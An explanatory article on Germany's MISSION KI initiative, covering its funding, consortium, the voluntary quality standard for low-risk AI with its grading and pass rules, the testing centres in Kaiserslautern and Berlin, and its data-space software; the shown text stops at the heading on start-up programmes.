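# MISSION KI: Germany's national initiative for AI quality and testing standards

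## What was MISSION KI, and who founded, funded and ran it?

MISSION KI was a German federal project that ran from May 2023 to December 2025. It aimed to help German companies turn research in artificial intelligence (AI, in German *Künstliche Intelligenz* or KI) into products that customers trust. The engineering academy acatech led the project, and the federal ministry for digital affairs funded it with about €32 million. Its best-known result is the MISSION KI quality standard of November 2025, a voluntary procedure for checking AI systems that the European Union's AI Act does not class as high-risk. The project also built an accompanying online testing portal, set up two centres for testing and demonstration, wrote software for exchanging data and ran programmes for start-ups.

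### The problem

The founders were responding to a gap between AI research and commercial products in Germany. In *Wissing launches initiative for AI innovations "Made in Germany"* (2023), acatech wrote that Germany led in basic AI research but that most successful AI products came from large US companies. Simon Boffen, the project's deputy manager, said much the same almost two years later in *Trusted AI as a Location Advantage* (2025), an interview with the internet industry association eco. Neither text quantifies the gap.

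Volker Wissing, the digital minister who launched the project, said that AI developers needed easy access to data, clarity about future standards and suitable funding. The project's three pillars closely match that list. The first, according to acatech's project page, *MISSION KI*, was to improve the data available for AI, chiefly by connecting data spaces, which are decentralised infrastructures where organisations share data under common rules while keeping control of it. The second was trustworthy AI, which included the quality standard and the two centres. The third was the growth of AI innovations, for which the project trained founders and introduced start-ups to small and medium-sized companies.

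The second pillar responded to a problem for buyers. In *MISSION KI* (2023), acatech wrote that many people regard AI as a black box because they cannot tell what a system does with data or how it arrives at a result. A hospital or town council choosing between two products had to rely on the suppliers' claims and had no common standard for comparing them. The electrical engineering association VDE, one of the project's partners, wrote in *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) that uniform criteria would let public purchasers compare AI products in a structured way.

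European law fills only part of that gap. The AI Act sorts applications by intended purpose into four risk tiers, which the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA summarises as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans applications in the unacceptable tier. High-risk systems must meet binding requirements, and their providers must demonstrate this through a conformity assessment. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties (a chatbot's users, for instance, must learn that they are dealing with a machine), and minimal-risk systems carry almost no duties. General-purpose AI, such as large language models, has separate rules. Weindauer and von Janowski (2024) of the testing venture TÜV AI.Lab stressed in *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* that the law regulates applications rather than the technology itself. The same image-recognition model may therefore be minimal-risk in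 a photo album and high-risk in a medical device. MISSION KI used "low-risk AI" for every permitted system below the high-risk tier, including those with transparency duties. The law gives buyers very little basis for judging these systems, and the project designed its standard for them.

### Standard, self-assessment, certificate, seal

The project's publicity did not always distinguish between standards, self-assessments, certificates and seals, and the differences matter. A standard is a document that sets out requirements or a procedure. Anyone may write one, and its authority depends on who wrote it and who follows it. In a self-assessment, a provider checks its own system. A certificate is a declaration by an independent body that a system meets stated requirements. A seal is a mark on a product or website that buyers take to mean the product has passed a defined test. The inspection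 company TÜV SÜD, for example, offers a test mark for AI that counts as low-risk under the AI Act, such as the software of mobile robots that coordinate their routes inside a factory.

The MISSION KI quality standard is designed for self-assessment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which lists it in a catalogue of tools without vetting them, describes in *MISSION KI* a procedure that a company can carry out alone, with the option of external validation. The procedure ends with a pass or a fail and a report, which the company writes about itself unless it brings in an outsider. Earlier descriptions were quite different. In November 2023 acatech and its partners announced a voluntary quality seal, and as late as March 2025 Boffen spoke of an "efficient quality certification".

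### From NITD to MISSION KI

Wissing launched MISSION KI in Berlin on 15 May 2023 as the National Initiative for AI-based Transformation to the Data Economy (NITD). The AI Act was still being negotiated, and Wissing was campaigning in Brussels for rules that left room for innovation and against bans on technologies. Data came first in the launch plan, followed by testing methods and a single centre to try them out. The project was meant to provide a basis for trustworthy and marketable AI applications by the end of 2025.

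Six months later, the emphasis had shifted towards quality. At a conference in Mainz on 24 November 2023, Wissing presented the name MISSION KI, plans for two centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern, and a consortium of six organisations that would draft testing standards. For acatech, MISSION KI was the short title of the entire national initiative. In *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023), VDE still called the parent project NITD and used the new name only for the testing partnership. Later texts follow acatech's usage.

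The Kaiserslautern centre opened in July 2024. In October 2024 the project publicly presented a first version of its standard, then called a "minimum standard", and went on to test it on real applications. The partners presented the final version and the testing portal at the AI Quality & Governance Day in Berlin on 26 November 2025. Funding ended at the end of that year, which left about five weeks of funded time to promote or correct the standard.

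### Its place in German AI policy

MISSION KI was part of the federal Digital Strategy, Germany's framework for digital policy up to 2025. In the *Digitalstrategie* (2022), the federal government promised to prioritise projects with leverage (*Hebelwirkung*) in three fields: networks and data, technical standards, and digital identities with modern public registers. In its German launch release, *Wissing startet Initiative für KI-Innovationen „Made in Germany"*, acatech counted MISSION KI among these "lever projects" (*Hebelprojekte*). The initiative's data spaces and testing standards touched two of the three fields.

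MISSION KI's standing was perhaps more modest than its title suggests. The Bundesregierung (2025) told parliament that the strategy comprised 173 projects in December 2024. In its October 2024 progress report, the Bundesregierung (2024) credited MISSION KI with bringing medium-sized firms and start-ups together and noted the opening in Kaiserslautern. The report does not mention the quality standard, whose first version came out that month.

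Two older documents form the background to MISSION KI. The first is the national AI Strategy, which the government updated in December 2020. According to the OECD's summary, its main aims are to make Germany competitive in AI, ensure responsible use for the common good, and anchor the technology in society through public dialogue. The second is the *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) from DIN, the German standards institute, and DKE, the electrotechnical standards commission of DIN and VDE. DIN's list of the roadmap's overarching recommendations begins with a conformity assessment and certification programme that would apply across industries. MISSION KI worked on a smaller part of the same problem. It covered only low-risk systems and did not require certification.

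### Who led it and who paid

An academy is an unusual host for a project of this kind. acatech has a mandate from the federal and state governments to advise politicians and the public on technology. Its members are scientists and engineers, and its senate includes leading figures from technology companies and the large research organisations. acatech's *Jahresbericht 2023* lists MISSION KI among its "transfer" projects, in which the academy goes beyond advice and builds networks of companies and researchers to put ideas into practice. It had done this before with the Mobility Data Space, an exchange for transport data that it prepared and then spun off.

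At the launch, acatech described the initiative as a neutral actor and said that the more than 100 senators would help put it into practice. Because the senators included company executives, "neutral" more plausibly meant that no single firm was in charge than that the initiative kept its distance from industry. Peyman Khodabakhsh led the project day to day for acatech, with Boffen as deputy.

Wissing's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport first funded MISSION KI. In 2025 responsibility passed to the new Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation. Boffen still named the old ministry as funder in March 2025, while VDE named the new one in its German release of 26 November, *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025). In late December, the entry *MISSION KI* (2025) in the OECD's database of national AI policies still listed the project under the old ministry.

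Press releases from the first to the last give a budget of €32 million for all three pillars, and acatech's project page gives €32.5 million. Rounding would explain the difference. Either figure is about €1 million a month over the life of the project.

### The consortium behind the standard

Six organisations worked on the standard. VDE called the ministry and acatech the "commissioning parties", and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, in *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), used the word *Angebotspartnerschaft*, a partnership formed to make an offer. Both expressions suggest that the six were closer to contractors than to co-founders. They were:

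- PwC Germany, an auditing and consulting firm. Hendrik Reese, its partner for responsible AI, was the firm's project lead.
- TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture that five TÜV inspection companies founded in October 2023. It develops measurable conformity criteria and test methods for AI, according to *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a profile by EUSAiR, a European project in which it also takes part.
- VDE, a technical association that writes standards, tests and certifies products, and gives advice.
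- Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute for applied research in AI and data analysis. It contributed an assessment catalogue for AI that it had already tried out with companies.
- The AI Quality & Testing Hub, a company that VDE and the State of Hesse set up together in December 2022. VDE gives its mission as promoting the quality of AI systems and making it verifiable.
- CertifAI, a joint venture of the testing company DEKRA, PwC Germany and a start-up fund of the city of Hamburg. Competition authorities cleared it in June 2023, as the law firm CMS reported in *Way cleared for international certification provider for AI* (2023).

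The six names on the list represent only four separate groups, because PwC Germany co-founded CertifAI and VDE co-founded the AI Quality & Testing Hub. The Hub, CertifAI and TÜV AI.Lab were all founded in the twelve months before the Mainz conference. Companies were evidently preparing for a market in AI testing before much of one existed. By November 2025, CertifAI was no longer listed as a partner in VDE's release, which gives no reason.

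All six have a commercial interest in the subject, directly or through their owners. VDE's is the clearest, since its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) advertises workshops and guidance for assessments under the MISSION KI standard. The AI Quality & Testing Hub markets its own testing framework, and Hesse's digital minister called AI quality and compliance "a real business case" in VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026). Fraunhofer IAIS lists AI assessments and help with the AI Act among its *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*. CertifAI's whole business is testing and certifying AI, according to DEKRA's *Reliable AI will revolutionize the automotive industry*. PwC Germany sells advice, and TÜV NORD, one of the owners of TÜV AI.Lab, sells testing, certification and consulting.

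People who test products for a living know which requirements a tester can check, and a standard drafted without them might well have stayed a list of principles. They also gain when a standard sends them customers. It seems unlikely that this standard was designed mainly for that purpose, because a company can complete the assessment without hiring anyone and the project released the software for it as open source. Still, a small firm that finds the procedure too laborious will probably turn for help to one of the organisations that wrote it.

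Neither the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) nor DIN was a member of the consortium, although both are often mentioned alongside it. DFKI ran the Kaiserslautern centre, which it describes in *TrustifAI* as a project led by acatech. VDE, which was a member, is DIN's partner in the DKE, but the document is not a DIN standard, despite the word "standard" in its title.

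## How does the quality standard assess an AI system?

An assessment under the MISSION KI quality standard compares two ratings for each quality, such as accuracy or data protection. The company first rates how much harm could follow if its AI system fell short on that quality, then grades the system on it from A to D. The system passes if every grade is high enough for the corresponding harm rating. Most of the standard's detail is meant to make the two ratings less arbitrary.

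### Six dimensions and fifteen criteria

The standard has six quality dimensions. In the OECD's catalogue, acatech lists 15 criteria under them:

| Quality dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to AI-specific attacks |
| Data quality, protection and governance | Data quality and integrity; protection of personal data; protection of proprietary data; data access |
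| Non-discrimination | Avoidance of unjustified bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation |
| Transparency | Traceability and documentation; explainability and interpretability; external communication |
| Human oversight and control | Human capacity to act; human supervision |

VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026), a short introduction for companies, defines performance as producing reproducible results that match a known right answer. A robust system still gives sensible results when the input is unusual or incomplete, or stops in a controlled way and informs the user. Fallback plans cover what happens after a failure and whether the damage is reversible. Data quality covers where the training data came from, how well they represent the cases the system will handle, and how carefully people labelled them. Human control means that people decide whether and how to use the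 system and can always intervene.

The dimensions overlap. VDE says non-discrimination is closely linked to reliability and data quality, because a system trained on poor data can hardly treat groups fairly. One bad dataset may therefore lower a system's scores on several dimensions.

### Where the criteria come from

Most of the criteria follow the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* almost word for word. A European Commission expert group published these guidelines in 2019. MISSION KI split one of their seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, into reliability and cybersecurity. It kept human oversight, data governance, transparency and non-discrimination, but left out accountability and the well-being of society and the environment. The criteria therefore don't cover a system's energy use, for example. Leaving out these requirements saves small firms work, but it also gives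 "trustworthy" a narrower meaning than the expert group intended.

The standard also needs a way to test systems against its criteria, and acatech names three German sources for this: a VDE specification, the Fraunhofer IAIS assessment catalogue, and a catalogue for AI cloud services published by the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

The method of measurement comes from VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, which Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote with experts from companies such as Siemens, SAP and BASF. The AI Ethics Impact Group had presented the VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators and observables) in 2020. A value such as reliability is too abstract to check, so the model breaks it into criteria. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions about the system, and each indicator has observables, which are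 the possible answers ranked from best to worst.

One indicator in the specification covers whether the system has a strategy for failures. To get an A, the highest grade, a system needs redundancy, a fallback such as a safe mode or kill switch, alerts to users, provider and authorities, a log that survives the failure, and a secure shutdown from which it can recover. A system with only a fallback and an alert gets an E, and one with none of these features gets a G, the lowest grade. Assessors can therefore grade a system without having to agree on what reliability means, though they may still disagree about facts such as whether a log exists.

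The letters reflect human judgments, unlike a temperature reading. Hauschke and Hildebrandt quote the Impact Group's warning that nobody can deduce the lower levels of the model from the higher ones, and that people have to make "normative decisions" at each stage. For example, somebody decided that failure planning needs a log to get an A but not to get an E.

The specification also has no pass mark, and it describes a product regardless of the risk that the product poses. A buyer could learn from it that a chatbot had earned a C for transparency, but not whether a C was good enough. MISSION KI therefore needed another source for the minimum ratings.

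MISSION KI drew on the Fraunhofer catalogue, which ties the requirements for an AI system to its use. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), a Fraunhofer IAIS guide, summarises the catalogue's steps. Assessors describe the application's purpose and rate the need for protection in each of six dimensions. Where the need is at least medium, they analyse the risks in detail, then set measurable targets that would reduce each risk to an acceptable level. MISSION KI's protection needs analysis follows the same pattern, which goes back to the BSI's long-established method for ordinary IT security. The criterion on proprietary data probably came from the Fraunhofer catalogue too, since the catalogue covers trade secrets and the EU guidelines do not list them.

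The BSI's contribution is harder to identify because acatech does not say which parts of the office's AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) MISSION KI used. The 2021 catalogue gives auditors criteria for cloud-based AI services, covering subjects that include robustness, data quality, explainability and bias. These subjects match several of the standard's dimensions, and an information security office would be an obvious source for the cybersecurity criterion.

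### From the use case to the report

The company begins by describing the use case, including the system's purpose, its main components and interfaces, and where it will operate. VDE adds data management and the system's limits to the description. The later steps depend on this description. According to the Fraunhofer guide, nobody can systematically assess an application of a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind most chatbots, until someone has defined the application's task. A language model can attempt almost anything, so asking whether it is reliable in general has no useful answer, but an assessor can check whether it gives a particular shop's customers the right return deadline.

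Next comes the protection needs analysis. The company considers what damage or disadvantage could arise if the system did not work as intended, and rates the need for each criterion as high, moderate or low. The ratings direct effort to where failure would hurt. acatech gives the example of an AI system that optimises the distribution of electricity. Its decisions rest on technical parameters, so non-discrimination matters little, whereas transparency matters a great deal because operators and regulators must be able to check why the system distributed power as it did. (The example is a slightly odd one for this standard. The AI Act classes safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk, and many of the medical diagnostic tools that acatech mentions alongside it are high-risk too. The passage still uses the draft name "minimum standard", so it may be left over from an earlier version.)

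A company can rule out any dimension except reliability, wholly or partly, under conditions that the protection needs analysis defines. acatech's reason for the exception is that reliability is fundamental to the quality of any AI application. The Fraunhofer catalogue makes the same exception and argues for it more fully. If an application needed no reliability, its errors would not even harm its owner's finances or reputation, and a program that produced random answers could replace it. The other dimensions also presuppose a system that works, since there is little point in checking whether a chatbot treats all customers equally if all its answers are nonsense.

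The company then works through the assessment catalogue and grades each observable from A, the strongest fulfilment, to D, which means the system does not meet the requirement. The grades correspond to concrete expectations that the company has carried out certain analyses, put certain measures in place or, where relevant, explicitly accepted a remaining risk. Documents and technical tests should support each grade. The company's own staff or outsiders may carry out the assessment, and external validation is optional.

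The standard includes a template for the final report. According to VDE's press release of November 2025, the report shows how far the system meets the requirements and where the company could improve it.

The result covers only the version of the system that the company assessed. It lapses if the intended purpose changes, if the company significantly modifies the system, or if outside conditions change materially. Outside changes include drift, where the data a system receives in use become less like the data it was trained on. The standard gives guidance on monitoring for such changes. Such changes matter most for products built on another company's language model, because the supplier may replace the model several times a year. In a self-assessment, the provider of the product decides whether a new model counts as a significant modification.

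### The assessment portal

The testing portal leads a company through these steps, stores the documentation in one place and gives access to technical tools for testing AI systems. According to acatech, the open-source code is on GitHub, so a company with the necessary skills can inspect or adapt it.

The portal may be the most useful part of the package for a firm without a quality department, since it turns a long document into a sequence of tasks. However, it cannot automate the whole assessment. Software can measure how often a model changes its answer when a user misspells a word, but it cannot establish whether a company consulted the people its product affects. DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), the slides of a workshop at which MISSION KI staff discussed machine-readable standards, describes combining automated tests with those that software cannot perform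 as an unsolved problem.

### Grades and the pass rule

A criterion usually has several indicators, so the assessors combine their grades into one. The system passes only if the combined grade for each criterion reaches the minimum that the protection need implies, which is an A for a high need. acatech states only this threshold, but moderate and low needs presumably allow lower grades, since rating the need would otherwise have little purpose.

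How the grades combine matters more than it may seem. acatech's summary contains no formula, but the parent specification does, and it shows what is at stake. Hauschke and Hildebrandt turn the letters into penalty points, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. For a criterion with *n* applicable indicators and scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the combined score is the rounded average:

*S* = round((*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*)

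An A and a B give (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which rounds up to 1, a B. With ordinary rounding, two As and a B average 0.33, which rounds down to 0, an A, so the weaker answer does not affect the result.

An average can hide grades lower than a B, so the specification marks some indicators as negative anchors, meaning that they are essential to the criterion. If a negative anchor gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G, whatever the other grades are. An A on a positive anchor is enough to give the criterion an A. Assessors leave out indicators that do not apply, such as privacy questions for a system that collects no personal data. These rules do not establish that MISSION KI kept the same calculation for its own four grades. If it did, a system with a B among its indicators could still earn the A that a high need requires, which would be impossible if the lowest grade counted instead.

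acatech's entry also leaves some doubt about the level at which the comparison takes place. Its account of the November 2025 standard applies the rule to each criterion. An older passage in the same entry has assessors reach an overall grade for each of the six dimensions and compare that with the need. Suppose that a system has a high need throughout transparency and earns A, A and B on the three criteria. It fails if the rule applies to each criterion. If assessors averaged the three into one grade for the dimension, it would pass. The account by criterion is the stricter of the two and explicitly describes the final version, so the example below follows it.

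### An invented example: a furniture shop's chatbot

An online furniture shop, for example, might have a chatbot that answers questions about delivery, returns and furniture care. The chatbot runs on a language model from an outside supplier. It can look up orders but not change them. It is subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act, so it counts as low-risk AI.

The shop's developers rate the protection needs for performance and robustness as high, because a customer who gets the wrong return deadline may be left with an unwanted sofa. They also rate protection of personal data as high, since an order contains a name and address. They rate accessibility as moderate because customers who cannot use the chat window can telephone instead. They rate protection of proprietary data as low because the chatbot draws its general answers from pages the shop has already published.

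The developers then grade the system. For personal data, they can show that the chatbot reveals an order only to a customer who enters both the order number and the postcode, that the shop deletes conversations after 30 days, and that testers tried and failed to extract other people's orders. They give the criterion an A. The need is high and requires an A, so the criterion passes.

For performance and robustness, the developers have a test with 500 questions from the shop's help pages, nearly all of which the chatbot answered correctly. But every question was neatly worded, and nobody tested spelling mistakes or questions about products that the shop does not sell. The developers therefore settle on a B, which fails the criterion because a high need requires an A.

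The chatbot fails even if every other criterion earns an A, because a good grade on one criterion does not make up for a shortfall on another. The shop can run the missing tests, correct the errors they reveal, pass difficult questions to a human and grade the criterion again. If the chatbot then passes, the result is valid only while the system and its use stay broadly the same. If the shop later let the chatbot assess whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the result would lapse because the purpose had changed. The chatbot would probably also fall outside the standard's scope, since the AI Act generally treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

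The developers could also pass more quickly without improving the chatbot. If they decided that a wrong return deadline is only a moderate problem, a B might be enough.

### How much a pass can show

acatech calls the outcome a "plausibility check". A pass means that the measures a company has documented appear appropriate to the needs it has identified. It does not quantify the risk that remains. Two chatbots could both pass even if one misled customers ten times as often as the other. This is a real limit, though a common error threshold would not remove it. An error rate that is harmless in a program that suggests words to a typist would be unacceptable in one that checks signatures on contracts. A standard for every kind of low-risk AI can hardly set one number for all of them.

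VDE's project manager, Nora Dörr, said in the November 2025 press release that "trustworthy AI becomes verifiable" with the standard. That is more than a "pass" alone offers a buyer, who can verify a claim only with access to the evidence behind it.

Self-assessment is the larger weakness. The provider describes the system, rates its protection needs, chooses the evidence and awards the grades, and it wants a favourable result. Even an honest provider can miss problems, because developers tend to test for failures they have already thought of and probably fixed. The protection needs analysis deserves the most suspicion, because rating a need too low weakens every later requirement for that criterion.

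The argument for this design is that it keeps costs low. Dörr said that start-ups and smaller companies have limited staff and money for bringing AI systems to market. Two years earlier, when the consortium was starting work, acatech's managing director Manfred Rauhmeier had said that the result must be usable, proportionate and adaptable, as Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) reported. This is reasonable for low-risk systems. An outside audit of the furniture shop's chatbot could easily cost more than the errors it prevented, and if the standard had required one, many small firms would have assessed nothing. A structured self-assessment at least makes a company write down its judgements. A customer can then read in the report that the shop rated wrong return deadlines as a moderate problem, and object.

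Cost justifies letting companies assess their own systems, but not treating their results as equal to an outsider's. Companies can get help from VDE, whose consultants analyse the use case with them, prepare the protection needs analysis and the quality assessment, and document the results jointly. This may well produce a more careful assessment than a small firm would manage alone, but an independent validation would have to come from somebody else, because the consultants helped to write the assessment.

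## What did the centres, trials and data projects produce?

MISSION KI opened a centre for companies in Kaiserslautern and one for the public in Berlin. It wrote open-source software for finding and sharing data, and ran two programmes for start-ups. The partners also tested the quality standard and test methods on real AI systems. These trials matter most for the standard, because a procedure that looks sensible on paper can still be too slow or vague for a small firm to use.

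### Advice in Kaiserslautern

Wissing and Daniela Schmitt, the economics minister of Rhineland-Palatinate, opened the first Innovation and Quality Centre (IQZ) at DFKI in July 2024, probably on Friday 19 July. Wolfenstein (2024) wrote in *New AI center in Kaiserslautern*, posted on the trade blog Xpert.Digital on Monday 22 July, that the ceremony had taken place "last Friday". acatech and DFKI ran the centre together, and DFKI called its share TrustifAI.

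The centre mainly offered advice. According to DFKI's *Innovation & Quality Center Kaiserslautern*, the staff introduced companies to open-source tools for testing AI, helped them choose which to use, and showed developers how to build quality checks into their work from the start. They also helped firms work out which of the AI Act's risk categories applied to a system, which a firm needs to know before it can use the quality standard.

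By spring 2025 the centre was also offering quality checks of individual applications, according to DFKI's *The Innovation and Quality Centre (IQZ) Kaiserslautern*, a text for visitors to that year's Hannover trade fair. Companies and start-ups could also attend workshops. idw's *Workshop „Leadership und vertrauenswürdige KI in der Praxis"* (2024) advertised a four-hour session in November on the demands AI places on managers.

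The centre accepted companies from any industry but focused first on health care. Hannover Messe's *New institution pushes the pace for "AI Made in Germany"* (2024) attributes this focus partly to the many medical, pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms in the region.

It is unclear whether the centre still operates. DFKI's page about the centre's services was still online in July 2026, seven months after the federal funding ended, but the page may have been out of date.

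### An exhibition in Berlin

The Berlin centre was an exhibition in a hall of the Deutsches Technikmuseum, the city's museum of technology, where people could learn about AI, try it and discuss its limits. MISSION KI had planned to open it by the end of 2024, but Xpert.Digital gives the opening date as 28 January 2025.

According to the Deutsches Technikmuseum's *A new guest in our museum*, visitors could talk to a language model, compete with an AI system at recognising images and look inside the human body through mixed-reality glasses. Other displays explained how AI works and how developers check its quality. Entry was free, and school classes could book tours and workshops.

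*Mission trust*, heise online's report from the opening, describes some of the exhibits. Wissing tried to put a parcel on a shelf with a two-armed warehouse robot and found the controls too fast. Software from brighter AI replaced the faces in a live video with other faces, a technique that protects passers-by when cars film the street. At another stand, an app called SkinDoc photographed the reporter's arm and analysed the skin. Nothing at the stand explained where the photographs went, and the reporter remarked that perhaps one simply had to trust it. The omission was awkward for an exhibition about trustworthy AI, since the project's own standard includes criteria for protecting personal data and for external communication.

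The exhibition was due to run for just under eleven months, until 21 December 2025. The hall now houses a display on digital sovereignty in mobility and logistics, open until 31 December 2026. Deutsches Technikmuseum's *Featured* attributes the new display to MobilitätDigital, another acatech project, which the transport ministry funds. Some of the old exhibits seem to have remained, including the image-recognition contest and a demonstration of how AI can improve posture at work.

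### Five applications in health care

In TrustifAI, DFKI set out to develop quality criteria and test methods that developers could apply while building a medical system. It then planned to try the methods on five applications. According to Hannover Messe, DFKI would also apply MISSION KI's own standards to those five applications.

They were an odd choice for a low-risk standard. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, explains in *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025) that medical devices which are AI systems, or contain one, usually count as high-risk. On the law as it stood at the end of 2025, the five applications would probably fall out as follows:

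| Application | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting skin cancer in magnified images of the skin | High-risk | Diagnostic medical device |
| Spotting risks from video before intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube | High-risk | Informs a medical procedure |
| Supporting decisions about tumour treatment | High-risk | Informs treatment |
| Forecasting demand for ambulances and planning the service | Possibly low-risk | The AI Act lists the dispatch of ambulances as high-risk, but long-range planning is a step removed from it |
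| Training psychotherapists in outpatient clinics | Depends on the design | Low-risk if it only offers practice, probably high-risk if it evaluates trainees |

Tests on demanding medical systems can still be useful for developing a low-risk standard. A tool that checks whether a skin-cancer detector changes its answer when the photograph is slightly darker would work just as well on an app that identifies garden plants. And if the standard's criteria caught known faults in the medical systems, that would be some evidence that they were the right criteria.

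The medical cases are much less useful for checking the protection needs analysis. In a cancer detector, almost every need that applies is high, so trials on such a system would barely test the moderate and low ratings, where a low-risk standard must be shown to require enough without requiring too much. The trials also couldn't show how much work the analysis is for a company with ten employees, because DFKI has AI researchers on hand. The ambulance forecast is the best match of the five.

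DFKI seems to have understood the scope of the standard differently from acatech. DFKI wrote of ensuring compliance with the minimum standard "particularly in high-risk applications", and its *Trustworthy AI* describes MISSION KI's testing standards as covering both low-risk and high-risk systems. The final document covers only low-risk systems. DFKI may have been counting its own medical methods as part of the standard, or the partners may have narrowed the scope after planning the trials.

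### Trials of the standard itself

The partners also tested the standard on applications outside DFKI's health projects. Boffen told eco in March 2025 that these tests would make sure the standard was practical for users.

No results have been found from these tests or from the five health applications. In spring 2025 DFKI still described the medical tests as upcoming. VDE named no tested product when it announced the final standard in November 2025, and in January 2026 acatech's entry in the OECD catalogue listed no use cases. It is therefore unclear which products the partners assessed, who graded them or what they found. The draft and final versions of the standard seem to differ, for example in whether a system has to pass on each dimension or on each criterion, but no evidence links that change to a trial.

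Even a short account would have helped companies decide whether to use the standard. They would want to know whether an assessment takes two days or two months, and whether two people who grade the same system separately give it the same letters. If one assessor gives a chatbot an A for robustness and another gives it a C on the same evidence, the result depends mostly on who did the grading. The partners could have measured agreement between assessors quite easily, using only a handful of systems.

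### Standards that software can read

An assessment takes time, and its result lapses whenever the company significantly modifies the system. As a possible remedy, MISSION KI staff worked with DIN and DKE on standards written so that software can apply them. DIN and DKE call these SMART standards, short for "Standard Machine Applicable Readable Transferable". MISSION KI staff presented the idea of SMART standards for AI at a workshop in Berlin in November 2024, and DKE published the workshop slides.

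The method has three steps. First, someone converts a requirement from a standard into machine-readable data. For example, a standard for systems that sort customer emails might allow spelling mistakes to change the result in at most 2% of cases. The data would contain the quantity to measure, the 2% limit and a reference to the right test tool and test data. Second, the tool tests the AI system and finds, say, that spelling mistakes change the result in 3.1% of cases. Third, software compares this figure with the limit and reports a failure.

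Philipp Heß of MISSION KI described this as a comparison of *Soll*, the required value, with *Ist*, the measured one. The result could support a company's own declaration or a third party's certificate. Developers could also add the test to their automated software release process, so that versions that failed would never reach customers. His colleague Achim Meyer pointed out that a company could rerun the checks each time it retrained its model.

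DIN and DKE estimate that SMART standards could cut companies' costs of applying standards by 48% to 64%. However, the two organisations would supply these standards themselves, and their estimate concerns the use of standards in general rather than AI testing.

Heß listed many obstacles. Companies must be able to find the relevant standards, and their requirements must be unambiguous and measurable. Someone has to produce machine-readable versions of the standards, link them to test tools and host the tools. Test platforms need interfaces for different kinds of AI model, must keep the test data secure, and must issue results in a form that others accept.

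Measurability is probably the hardest of these. Heß divided existing AI standards into three groups, which cover the management of an organisation, processes such as data selection, and the properties of AI systems. His slide has a question mark where operational requirements should come next. The MISSION KI standard has much the same gap. It sets no common error rate, so software would often have no number to compare with a measurement.

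Heß also listed general weaknesses of formal standards, drawn from surveys of companies. Reaching consensus takes a long time, taking part and buying the documents cost money, and the standards bodies have only weak links to start-ups and open-source developers. He listed the strengths of formal standards as legitimacy, wide distribution and their role in putting legal requirements into practice. The weaknesses matter a lot here because start-ups were among the quality standard's main intended users.

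A working group within the digital standards initiative of DIN and DKE was next to try the method out in practice, with MISSION KI contributing its minimum standard. At the time of the workshop, thirteen months before the project ended, the industry and the AI system for the trial had not yet been announced. VDE did not mention machine-readable requirements when it announced the finished standard a year later.

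### Finding data across data spaces

The project's data work responded to a complaint that German companies hold valuable data that AI developers cannot find or use. Data spaces address part of this problem. Companies on an ordinary platform upload their data to an operator who sets the terms, but in a data space, as acatech describes it, they choose whom to deal with and agree on how much data to share, for how long and for what purpose. This may be acceptable to companies that are unwilling to put their data on a competitor's platform. Besides the Mobility Data Space, acatech led a pilot data space for culture.

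Each new data space may have its own catalogue and way of describing data. A developer who wants to forecast demand for ambulances, for example, might need traffic data from one data space and health data from another. MISSION KI wanted to let such a developer find both without learning two systems, and it relied on FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) Digital Objects to do this.

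A FAIR Digital Object has four parts:

- a persistent identifier, which works like the ISBN of a book and stays the same when the data move to another server
- metadata, which describe what the data contain
- operations, which tell software what it can do with the object
- the bit sequence, which is the data themselves

A common form lets a search service collect descriptions from many data spaces, and lets software follow an identifier to the right record wherever it is. The owner can publish the description and still require a contract for the data, so the developer can find the traffic data before negotiating for it. Meyer's slides compare the approach to TCP/IP, the rules that let computers of any make exchange data over the internet. They also note that existing databases are easy to connect, which should make the objects cheaper to adopt than a new central catalogue.

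Meyer also wanted to use data spaces for AI testing. A company may not want to give its model to a tester, and the tester has reason to keep the test data secret, because a developer who has seen it can train the model to pass. In Meyer's design, the company sends its model and the tester sends the test data to a neutral computing provider, which runs the test in a protected environment. His example was the services of Pontus-X, a network for exchanging data and computing services.

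Boffen told eco that the project tested its data software in the Mobility Data Space and Pontus-X, and designed it for others to reuse. He did not say how many datasets or companies took part. Those numbers matter because a common identifier is of little use until many data owners adopt it.

MISSION KI was fairly loosely connected to Gaia-X, a European initiative for common rules on cloud services and data exchange. acatech lists Gaia-X as a related project, alongside its own two data spaces, and does not present MISSION KI as part of it. Pontus-X, which builds on the Gaia-X rules, provided a more practical link. acatech also planned to work with European bodies such as the Data Spaces Support Centre so that the German software would be compatible with data spaces elsewhere.

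### Help for start-ups

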